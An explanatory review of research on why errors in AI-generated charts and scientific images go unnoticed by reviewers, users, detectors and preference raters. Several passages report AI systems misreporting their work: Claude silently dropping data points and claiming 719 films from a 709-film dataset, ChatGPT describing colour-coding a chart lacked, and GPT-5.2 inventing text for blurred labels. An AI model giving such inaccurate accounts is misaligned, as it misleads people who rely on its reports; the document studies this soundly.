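In most of these public cases, people seem either not to have looked or not to have acted afterwards, unlike the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it.

The rat figure is the clearest case. At least one reviewer saw the problem and reported it, but the journal had no effective way to stop publication when the authors ignored the request. Training reviewers to spot AI images would not have fixed this. In the autism case, anyone who read the labels would have found nonsense, so the reviewers most likely skipped the figure or didn't consider checking it part of their job. With the Iranian pictures, each organization could assume that the previous one had checked them.

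The tape measure is harder to classify because the journal's editors haven't explained how they checked the picture, so it's unclear how closely they looked. They were probably more interested in the casts than in the tape measure.

It's tempting to conclude that a fault was obvious because outside readers caught it quickly, but there are far more readers than reviewers. If each person who looks has an independent chance *p* of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of *n* people notices is:

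1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing an error, two reviewers have about a 2% chance of catching it between them, but 300 readers have a 95% chance. One PubPeer comment therefore doesn't show that a typical reviewer would have noticed the numbers on the tape measure. The rat is different, because so many people recognized the problem at once.

Reviewers can also miss problems after someone has told them where to look. Journals had corrected 55 of the problematic articles in the brain-injury audit, but nine of those still had image problems afterwards. Either the correction was incomplete or Aquarius and colleagues found new problems.

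### Why subtle errors rarely become cases

An error becomes a public case only if it gets past review and somebody later notices and reports it. Obvious errors are much more likely to be noticed and reported, so they will be overrepresented in a collection of public cases.

Suppose journals publish 1,000 faulty AI-made figures, 100 with obvious faults and 900 with subtle ones. If readers report 90% of the obvious faults and 1% of the subtle ones, 99 cases will become public, 90 of them obvious. Someone who studied only those cases would think that about 91% of faulty figures had obvious faults, when the true share is 10%.

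Lisnic and colleagues compared the misleading posts they audited with an earlier collection of 1,143 charts that people had tagged online as misleading. In the earlier collection, 57% of the charts had faults of design or perception, compared with 11% of the audited posts, and only 7% were accurate charts with a misleading message. The comparison is rough because the topics and definitions differ, but people seem to notice and share strange axes far more readily than bad arguments.

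Even errors that auditors can find usually go unreported. Nobody had publicly flagged 231 of the 243 problematic articles on brain injury before Aquarius and colleagues examined them, although some were more than ten years old. None of the 78 papers that Bucci identified appeared on PubPeer.

After the rat figure, Bik warned that more realistic AI-generated figures had probably already entered the scientific literature. Two years later, she said in Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* that "we can no longer distinguish fake from real". If so, the number of publicly known cases will become a less reliable measure of how common the problem is as image models improve. A fall in that number could mean either that there are fewer errors or that they are harder to detect.

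Surveys ask researchers about image falsification directly, so nobody has to detect it. In *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research*, 39 of 284 respondents (13.7%) admitted to some form of image falsification in the previous five years, and three (1.1%) said they had used AI for it. Respondents most often reported choosing unrepresentative images to support a conclusion, which an auditor couldn't detect from the published image because the image itself is genuine. These are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of papers in the audits, and some respondents may not have admitted what they had done.

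## Observations of people using AI to make charts

Audits of published figures show which errors got past reviewers, but not how the reviewers worked. Researchers have recently started watching people make charts with AI assistants and interviewing them about how they check the results. In most of these studies, participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had told them to look for errors.

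### Twenty novices with ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people aged 18 to 30 who had no training in data analysis or graphic design and no experience with charting tools, not even Excel. Each person gave ChatGPT a dataset about films or cars and used it for three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres typically perform better. They had no time limit and, once satisfied with their charts, wrote down three to five insights from them.

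Three researchers with experience in visualization design then reviewed all 60 sessions and 178 charts. They found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that didn't suit the data, such as money in scientific notation (68), and truncated axes (50). They classed 22 charts as unusable because nobody could interpret them, and another 20 as less usable. Together, these 42 charts (24%) had serious problems. The counts depend on the researchers' judgement. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't measure how often they had initially agreed.

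Participants wrote down only 11 factually wrong insights, about 4% to 6% of the total. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems, but such problems were common, so this is weak evidence that they caused the mistakes.

### The same data, opposite trends

Two participants asked about trends in film budgets and earnings, and ChatGPT drew them line charts with almost identical designs. The charts showed opposite trends, because one plotted the mean for each year and the other plotted the total.

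This can happen when the number of films changes. Suppose a dataset has 10 films from one year, with an average budget of $40 million, and 30 films from a later year, with an average of $30 million. The average has fallen by a quarter, but the total has risen from $400 million to $900 million. Charts of the average and the total would both be arithmetically correct, but the chart of totals would give the wrong answer to a reader who wanted to know whether a typical film had become more expensive.

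This choice is easy to miss because the chart has no visible fault. Checking the chart's values against the spreadsheet wouldn't help much either, since neither the mean nor the total appears there. A reviewer would have to know which calculation ChatGPT had used and decide whether it suited the question. Lee and colleagues found that participants were often unaware that ChatGPT was making such decisions for them.

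### Checking when something looks wrong

Participants were fairly happy with the results, rating their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. In interviews, seven linked their trust to how well ChatGPT followed instructions, and eight to how clear the charts looked. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", but that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

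A chart's clarity is not a good reason to trust its data, and neither is the fact that it follows the instruction. If someone asks how film budgets have changed, a chart of totals follows the instruction as well as a chart of averages and can look just as clear. But the evidence that people trust charts for these reasons comes from interviews, not from an experiment.

Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify data, each by a different person. These mostly involved asking ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the numbers, which isn't an independent check. When one participant used ChatGPT to verify a chart, the reply described colour-coding that the chart didn't have.

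More often, people reacted only after something had visibly gone wrong, and even then they often couldn't fix it. Eleven of their 16 attempts to remove clutter failed. ChatGPT never identified any of the 42 unusable or less usable charts as faulty, though it suggested an optional improvement for 30 of them.

Taking more control didn't reliably produce better charts. Participants specified parts of the design or questioned the output in 37 sessions, and left most decisions to ChatGPT in the other 23. The rate of design flaws didn't detectably differ between the two groups, but all the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions, partly because some participants asked for designs that couldn't work.

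Three out of 20 is too small a sample to give a precise rate of checking. If these people were a random sample of novices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. It is unlikely to be as high as half, because then there would be only about a 0.1% chance that three or fewer people in a group of 20 would try to verify their data in sessions like these. But the participants weren't a random sample, since most were students, and they had nothing to lose if a chart was wrong. The researchers also identified these attempts from what people typed, so they would have missed anyone who silently compared a chart with what they knew about cars.

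Newer or different assistants may produce fewer visible problems. When Lee and colleagues gave the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of the resulting charts were unusable, and they averaged 0.72 and 1.05 design flaws respectively, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first charts. But Claude often left out data points without saying so, and it reported analysing 719 films from a dataset of 709. People who check a chart only when it looks wrong would have less reason to check these, even though some were missing data.

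### A larger sample of conversations

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks for similar behaviour in many more conversations, though with much less detail about each. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% of them produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. When they did, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

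These differences fit the idea that people examine finished-looking work less closely, but they are small and could have other explanations. People may have tested the artifact outside the chat, or the task may have depended less on facts. As far as the published figures show, the artifacts also weren't mainly charts.

### How practitioners say they check

People who make charts for a living report more checking. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 visualization practitioners from eight countries in September and October 2025. Most said they didn't fully trust the models, and 11 described cases where a model had made something up. The table lists their most common checks and an error each could miss. Some people described several checks, so the numbers overlap.

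| Check | Practitioners, of 18 | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 | A plausible wrong value, such as 7.8 for 8.7 |
| Spot-checking a few values | 5 | A wrong value among those not checked |
| Checking descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 | Two values attached to each other's labels |
| Running the code | 4 | Code that runs but does the wrong calculation |
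| Comparing with the raw data | 3 | A correct total where the question needed an average |
| Asking the same or another AI model to check | 3 | A mistake that both models make |
| Reading the code | 2 | A fault in the data that the code doesn't handle |

The most common check, which one practitioner described as a "sniff test", was therefore the least likely to find a hidden data error. Spot checks are better, but how much better depends on the error. If one of a chart's 12 values is wrong, checking three at random gives a 25% chance of finding it. But if the assistant used the wrong year's column for the whole chart, checking a single value could be enough.

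Some practitioners couldn't do the more thorough checks, either because chart tools often return a picture without the code behind it or because they worked in Excel or Tableau and didn't know how to code. One said the biggest worry was code or analysis that looks fine but is "slightly wrong".

Visible errors could still take a lot of work to fix. One practitioner asked for a map with certain states shaded, but the model missed one. When asked to add it, the model also shaded the rest of the eastern seaboard, and on the next attempt it added Canadian provinces. The practitioner eventually finished the map by hand.

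Spivak and colleagues caution that their counts don't estimate how common each practice is. The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, so someone who reads code may not have mentioned it. Others may have described what they do on important projects, or what they think they ought to do.

Two studies of text answers show why self-reports of checking are hard to interpret. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed people about verifying chatbot answers. 94.7% said they did so some but not all of the time, and only 14 people, about 1.4%, said they always did. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded what users did with the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with users hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time.

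These results came from different people and don't contradict each other, since someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they check some of the time. Self-reports also can't show whether the checks work, because people can't report errors they missed.

### Analysts who were told to check

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses that they knew might be wrong. The analyses were real answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early version of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. Participants could see the tool's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. They first did a practice task with a deliberate error, to put them on their guard.

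The analysts carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. They usually began by working out what the AI had done (41 of the 52 checks), often consulting the data as they went. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned mainly to the data to investigate it. Like the novices, they looked harder once they were suspicious, but reading the AI's steps could make them suspicious before a result looked odd.

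Across all 52 listed checks, analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 faulty analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 correct ones (46%). Analysts could later dismiss a suspicion, so these percentages aren't true hit and false-alarm rates. They do suggest that even professionals who have the code and data, and have been warned that there might be errors, sometimes suspect nothing wrong with a faulty analysis.

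Reading the AI's explanation could also mislead analysts. In one task, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI added up all the units returned instead of counting the different products. One analyst looked through the original data and used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. This repeated the AI's misinterpretation of the question, so the AI's result matched and the analyst accepted it.

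Knowing the subject sometimes helped more than technical skill. Another analyst questioned a list of top Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. Errors were often quicker to spot when the output listed the AI's assumptions, such as what a column meant.

These analysts were checking calculations and tables, not charts that the AI had drawn. They also hadn't collected the data or written the prompts, and couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions.

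### Scientists with their own data

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study where cells sit within tissue. The biologists used Claude Science, an AI tool for scientific analysis, on their own data, so they had a stake in the result. All ten inspected images to check the tool's work. For example, a scientist can lay the cell boundaries a program has drawn over the original tissue image and see whether they follow the visible cells.

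But the assistant's pictures often weren't enough for this. It produced 75 visualizations across the ten sessions, none of them interactive, and four of the scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer. One asked the assistant to check its cell boundaries and received plots of the cells it had flagged, but wanted to see the actual cells. That scientist got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

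The large contrast with the novices has several possible causes. The biologists knew their tissue samples, had familiar viewers, needed the results for their own research and knew that researchers were watching. The study can't separate these influences, and it doesn't report what share of the assistant's errors the biologists found.

### What made people rely on a tool less

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research tested with 577 US adults whether people rely less on a tool when they find errors in its work. Each person saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a simple diagram of connected boxes. At random, one, three or five of the ten were wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

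Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. They won 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance of winning was worth.

| Error rate people saw | Average bid | Expected winnings at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
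| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Seeing more errors reduced bids by only about 6 cents, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since people had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could do it well, and ten examples are limited evidence about any tool.

Errors on simple diagrams did not clearly put people off more than errors on complex ones, although Anthis and colleagues had expected them to. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up analysis, the effect was larger among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

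The experiment measured how people respond to errors they know about, because everyone saw a summary of the tool's results before bidding. Outside the experiment, users have to find the errors themselves, and the ones they miss can't make them more cautious. If a tool gets 30% of its diagrams wrong and a user notices only a third of the errors, the tool will seem to get 10% wrong.

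## Trials of aids to checking

Researchers and journals have tried several ways to help people notice more errors. Some give the reviewer something to compare the picture with, such as a data table or the original photograph. Others involve training the reviewer, adding a second reviewer, or using software for part of the work. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as finding duplicated images in scientific papers or checking facts in text.

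### Data tables, code and sampled values

A data table beside a chart lets the reviewer compare numbers instead of judging heights by eye, and the code shows how the assistant calculated them. Gu and colleagues watched analysts who had both, and these analysts suspected a problem in 72% of the faulty analyses. But the study had no group without the data and code, so it can't show how much they helped.

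A checker with the data still has to know what to compare. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, gave four AI models a chart and its data file, which held 100 records of emergency calls and five planted faults. All four models noticed a missing value. Only GPT-5 noticed that different places had the same map coordinates. It was also the only model to find and fix, without a hint, two timestamps for one call that were an hour apart. Five faults are too few to measure accuracy, but the pattern makes sense, because a missing value can be seen in one column, whereas finding a contradiction requires comparing two.

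Some of the repairs would have caused new errors. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted a whole record because its ZIP code was corrupted. A second AI agent caught this, but a chart drawn from the shortened file would have looked normal.

Checking every value takes time, so reviewers often recompute a sample. If *m* of a chart's *n* values are wrong and the reviewer checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong value is:

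1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a chart with 12 values:

| Wrong values | Reviewer checks 3 | Reviewer checks 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 75% | 97% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

A sample of six would therefore catch most charts with several wrong values, but miss half of those with a single slip.

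### Originals and difference images

Reviewers can check an edited picture against the original photograph, just as they can check a chart against its data table. A program can subtract one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, to make a difference image. Identical areas come out black, so if an edit changed only the number on a road sign, the number would stand out.

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe how the American Society for Microbiology's journals used difference images to check for duplicates rather than changes. When software flagged two supposedly different images as duplicates, a specialist inspected them and then subtracted one from the other in Photoshop. A black result confirmed that they were the same. This step removed the software's false alarms, so the journals' experience doesn't show how many unrequested changes a reviewer would find with difference images.

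The method should work best when an edit leaves the rest of the picture untouched. Many AI editors slightly alter the whole photograph, so the reviewer has to ignore small differences and may miss a faint but real change. If an edit moves the parts of an infographic to make room for a new item, nearly every outline will show up as a change.

Journals can also ask authors for their original image data. During the microbiology journals' one-year pilot, staff consulted the editors about 12 difficult cases. The journals withdrew their acceptance of six manuscripts because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or couldn't supply the originals. Resolving a duplication took about 14 emails on average. Fixing a figure took staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards.

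But the journals asked for originals only after finding something suspicious, so a well-forged blot that matches no other image wouldn't have prompted a request. Luo and colleagues proposed collecting the originals for every paper, which would cover such forgeries, but they didn't test this.

### Provenance records

C2PA is a technical standard for recording where a file came from. Cameras, editing programs and AI tools that support it can attach a record of how they made or changed the file, with a digital signature that stops matching if someone tampers with the contents.

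These records help reviewers judge whether an image is authentic more than whether it is correct. In the Maine police case, the public could have learned from a record that the officer had used ChatGPT, but not that the labels on the packages had changed. An AI-made chart can have a complete, valid record and still show 7.8 instead of 8.7. A missing record means little, because a screenshot doesn't keep the image's record. Reviewers would probably benefit most when the record leads them to an earlier version of the image that they can compare with the new one.

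### Training and checklists

Short training can make people better at recognizing AI images, though they still miss many. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people caught 42% of AI-generated images before studying a few examples and 56% afterwards. They also wrongly flagged fewer real images, 18% instead of 22%. On those averages, d′, which measures how well people tell AI images from real ones regardless of how readily they flag images, rises from about 0.6 to 1.1.

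The kind of training may not matter much. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) summarizes an experiment that taught people to recognize AI-made faces by pointing out visual flaws, showing how the faces are generated, or both. All three groups became more accurate and more confident than untrained people.

Telling people which items they got wrong helps less reliably. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged deepfake videos, learned the right answer for each one, and judged them again. They improved overall but repeated some mistakes and made new ones. Their confidence often didn't match their accuracy.

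All of this training was in judging authenticity. Chart reviewers would need to be taught other skills, such as tracing a value to its source or checking which year a calculation starts from.

Checklists direct reviewers' attention to parts of the picture they might otherwise skip. How much a checklist helps them catch depends on how specific it is. To answer "Is the data complete?", a reviewer has to work out what complete means, while "Are there 15 bubbles?" needs only a count. The yes-or-no checks in *IGENBENCH* are specific in this way. A checklist can't cover an error that its writer didn't think of, and it may draw attention away from one, as the hidden-dinosaur experiment suggested.

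### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Out of 50 faulty charts, 8 would get through, compared with 20 for one reviewer.

Their misses probably won't be independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but now both miss:

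½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.7² = 25%

If two equally skilled reviewers work separately, the share of errors that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Here that is 0.16 + 0.09, or 25%. In the extreme case, both reviewers miss the same errors, so the second catches nothing new and 40% still get through.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound charts by mistake, and one flag is enough to require a recheck, 19% of sound charts will be rechecked. Among 950 sound charts, that is about 180, compared with 95 for a single reviewer.

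In the 2016 search by Bik and colleagues, the second and third reviewers saw only the papers that the first had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find errors she had missed. To catch more errors, each reviewer needs to check everything before seeing the others' answers.

Pairing reviewers who tend to miss different things should also help. One could check the numbers against the spreadsheet while the other reads the chart as its audience would. Pairing a reviewer with software might help for the same reason. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that people and automatic detectors made different errors, and that groups of people did better when they had a detector's results.

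### Chart checkers and duplicate-image software

Some chart checkers apply fixed design rules. Fan and colleagues' tool, for example, extracts the data from a picture of a line chart and checks for a truncated axis, an inverted axis and a misleading aspect ratio. It then marks the faults and draws a corrected version beside the original. The tool helped readers resist misleading charts, according to *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025). But such tools cover few types of chart and fault, or work only with particular charting software.

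ChartChecker, a browser plug-in by Biselli and colleagues, extends this approach to bar charts and to further faults such as uneven scales and multiple axes. The 15 people who tried it were satisfied overall, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more faults. Both tools get their data from the chart itself, so neither can find a wrong value if the bar is drawn to match it.

Duplicate-image software has had more practical testing. In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), Sholto David found 74 papers with duplicated images by eye, and the program Imagetwin found 41 more. He also worked up to three times faster with the program, according to The Publication Plan's *image duplication in scientific papers* (2024).

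Two scientists who reviewed the study criticized it for using one person for both searches and asked for examples of false positives. The order of the searches may also have favoured the software, since David had already checked every paper once before using it. Even so, a second look without the software would probably not have found 41 more papers.

Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports a smaller trial at the American Association for Cancer Research, which had the same weakness. Five editors checked 27 manuscripts by eye and then again with the program Proofig. They found 5 duplications by eye, taking 8 minutes per manuscript, and 11 with Proofig, taking 4.4 minutes.

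The association's journals then used the program on 1,367 manuscripts. Editors reviewed its results and sent authors 207 queries, 12 of which turned out to be mistaken. The roughly 94% of queries that were right reflect the editors' judgement as well as the software's accuracy. Bik now uses both programs, but told Times Higher Education (*New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*) that they "are not perfect" and that investigators also still search by eye.

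### AI-image detectors

Checking for duplicates won't catch a newly generated blot, so journals might use software that estimates whether AI made an image. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* tested three free detectors on 48 genuine blots from 2015 and 48 that ChatGPT had made with DALL-E 3 in 2024. The last column below shows what the results would mean for a set of images in which 5% are AI-made.

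| Detector | AI-made blots flagged | Genuine blots flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 96% | 46% | 10% |
| Hive Moderation | 19% | 13% | 7% |
| Illuminarty | 71% | 58% | 6% |

If 5% of blots were AI-generated, flagging every image would be right 5% of the time, and flags from Hive Moderation and Illuminarty would be very little better. Is It AI? could distinguish AI-generated blots from genuine ones quite well, but at its normal setting it would wrongly flag 435 of every 950 genuine blots.

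Is It AI? gave very different results on cropped images. When the blots showed two columns instead of four, it flagged only 58% of the AI-made ones and 8% of the genuine ones. The crop lowered all its scores but hardly changed how well it separated the two groups (the AUC was 0.90 in both cases). A journal would therefore need to test a detector on the kind of images it receives before choosing a threshold. The AI-made blots were also fully generated by an older model, and in Luo and colleagues' test Is It AI? did worse on real images that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had altered.

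### Vision-language models as checkers

Vision-language models could in principle check charts of any type. In March 2025, Pandey and Ottley reported that the best of four models answered 30% of CALVI's trick questions correctly, compared with the human average of 39%. The comparison is rough because the models answered every trick question while each person answered only a sample, but the models clearly weren't ready to check charts for people. The four included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old.

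Newer models read charts much better. Seto and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered more than 90% of ordinary chart-reading questions correctly. They then tested these two models and Claude Opus 4.5 on 2,855 misleading charts and on 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading features. They gave the models a list of possible faults with definitions, and the models had to name the faults in each chart or return an empty list.

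| Model | Faults wrongly named per misleading chart | Faults wrongly named per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A reviewer using one of these models would get about one to two false warnings per sound chart. Some of the warnings were matters of opinion, since the most common was that something was too small. Claude was the best of the three at naming misleading features, although it had scored lowest on the reading questions (partly because the scoring program misread its long answers). So a high score for reading charts doesn't mean a model is good at criticizing them.

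The models in *True (VIS) Lies* had a harder task, judging 2,336 posts about COVID-19, half of them misleading, without a list of faults to look for. Their scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 16 models, at 0.23. If it missed misleading posts as often as it wrongly flagged sound ones, it judged about 62% of the posts correctly. The score may be low partly because the answer key was one person's judgement.

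Results can be much better when a system guides the model through the task. *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) describes a checking tool built from Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 that extracts a chart's data, then works through a list of 74 known faults in steps. The tool had an F1 score of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Seto and colleagues also supplied a list and used newer models, so the list alone can't explain the difference. The two tests used different charts, prompts and scoring, and nobody has run both systems on the same charts.

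*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* reports that models resist misleading designs better when they first turn the chart into a table and answer questions from that, since a table has no truncated axis to exaggerate a difference. Using a table can't correct a false number in the chart, because the number goes into the table too. MisVisFix lets users upload the original dataset, which gives the model something independent to compare the chart with. Seto and colleagues suggest that models could be good at this comparison, but they didn't test it.

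Scientific images are difficult for models as well. In *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in images from biology, chemistry and physics by changing, removing, adding or swapping details. They found that current models couldn't reliably locate the errors or repair them without damaging something else.

A model may also report details that aren't visible. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred labels in scientific charts so that nobody could work out the original text. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of these cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. The two models had described the unblurred charts about equally well. Developers can easily test for this by including some unreadable labels when they evaluate a checker.

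More reasoning may not fix these problems if the model misperceives the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. Errors in visual perception, including judgements of size and alignment, accounted for 53% of the failures, and faulty logic for only 5%. Most of the rest involved things that the picture implied but didn't show. The tasks weren't about charts, but a model also has to judge size and alignment to notice that a bar doesn't match its label.

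Newer models will probably do better, since GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol when reading infographics. But the results from Seto and colleagues are a reason to measure fault-finding separately from reading.

### Do people use an AI's warning or just follow it?

Even an accurate checker helps only if people respond to it well, and they don't always follow it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people decided whether statements were truthful or deceptive after seeing a model's prediction. When the model was 90% accurate, they were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. If they were at chance whenever they ignored the model, they must have relied on it in about 65% of cases (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.76). With a much weaker model, they were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly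 more often than the model alone.

People can also follow an AI too readily. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in text, using cases where the AI wasn't very confident. Displays that included the AI's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they gave no overall gain. Showing only the evidence and search results raised accuracy to 79.3% in cases where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong.

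People are poor at detecting lies and cannot easily check an AI's claim that someone is lying, but reviewers with the source data can test a warning themselves. They can confirm or reject "Cell B7 is 8.7, but the bar is labelled 7.8" in a few seconds. If the warning is only "this chart is probably wrong", they have to trust the checker or search the whole chart. The fact-checking results support specific warnings, but that experiment used text, and *Fooling the Mind Twice* calls for controlled trials of whether detector results and explanations improve people's judgements of deepfakes.

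Warnings should also come early. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) cites evidence that readers can mostly keep their first impressions of a misleading chart even when it attracts many rebuttals. A checker that runs before publication avoids this problem because readers never see the faulty version.

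## Human ratings in training and evaluating multimodal assistants

If raters miss an error while helping to train an image model, the model may learn to make it more often, whereas a reviewer who misses the same error before publication lets through one faulty picture. Developers also use human ratings to compare finished models and to decide whether an AI judge can replace people.

### How votes become a reward

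In preference training, raters see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices by scoring each picture, and the developer trains the image model to make pictures that score higher.

Reward models often use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater chooses picture A over picture B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

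P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the votes as well as possible.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model this way on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them. They then had the image model generate 24 pictures for each prompt and trained it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If voters don't notice a wrong number, the reward model can't learn from their votes to penalize it.

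### When the prettier chart wins

Suppose raters compare a correct chart with a prettier one that shows 7.8 instead of 8.7. Those who see the error choose the correct chart, and the rest choose the prettier one 60% of the time. If a share *s* of raters see the error, the share who choose the correct chart is:

*s* + 0.4 × (1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.6*s*

This exceeds one half only if *s* is more than 1/6. If fewer than one rater in six sees the error, the wrong chart gets the higher score and training favours it.

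| Raters who see the error | Raters who choose the correct chart | Correct chart's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 50% | 70% | +0.85 |

Adding raters makes the problem worse when few of them see the error. If 10% see it, a single rater chooses the correct chart 46% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters would choose it only about 21% of the time. This happens because most raters prefer the wrong chart, and a larger vote reflects that preference more reliably.

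The threshold also depends on how attractive the wrong chart is. If raters who miss the error choose the wrong chart 80% of the time, more than 37.5% of all raters must notice the error for the correct chart to win. If the two charts look equally good, even a few raters who notice the error are enough.

Raters who have only the picture can't tell that a value is wrong when it matches its label, so *s* is zero for such errors. Even people who have the data may not check it. Novices who made charts with ChatGPT rarely did, though paid raters might be more careful.

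The reward model may also be worse than the raters at detecting errors. It can probably learn from votes to favour attractive colours more easily than to check whether a bar matches one number in a long prompt.

### How well raters judge charts

*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) compared the judgments of ten computer science undergraduates with labels that five experts had assigned or checked. In one task, the students judged whether an AI-made copy of a chart was acceptable. In another, they judged whether an AI had edited a chart correctly without changing anything else. Their judgments matched the labels for 95.6% of the 315 copies and 89.3% of the 335 edits.

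About half of the charts in each set were faulty. Assuming the students judged every case, they caught 91% of the faulty copies and 79% of the faulty edits even if all their mismatches were missed faults. This is encouraging for raters who have something to compare a chart with. But in a separate sample of 159 faulty charts from leading models, 77% had at least two kinds of error, so a student could correctly reject such a chart without noticing a wrong number.

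The students did much worse when they compared two versions of a chart, one with a deliberate flaw. They matched the expected answer on 64.8% of the pairs with a flaw in visual style and 66.7% of those with a flaw in colour. Wu and colleagues suggest that the students got tired and were lenient towards subtle flaws, but they based this on a qualitative review and didn't measure fatigue.

Some students may have seen the flaw and not minded it, since they could answer that both charts were good and the style flaws included lines that were somewhat too thick or too thin. The pairs also didn't test plausible wrong values, because the flaw in the data display was a whole series missing from the plot but still in the legend.

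### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Researchers often report how well raters agree, because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. But raters who miss the same errors also agree. Suppose two raters check 100 charts, of which 20 have obvious faults, 20 have plausible but wrong values and 60 are sound. If both raters flag only the obvious faults, they agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) but miss half of the faulty charts.

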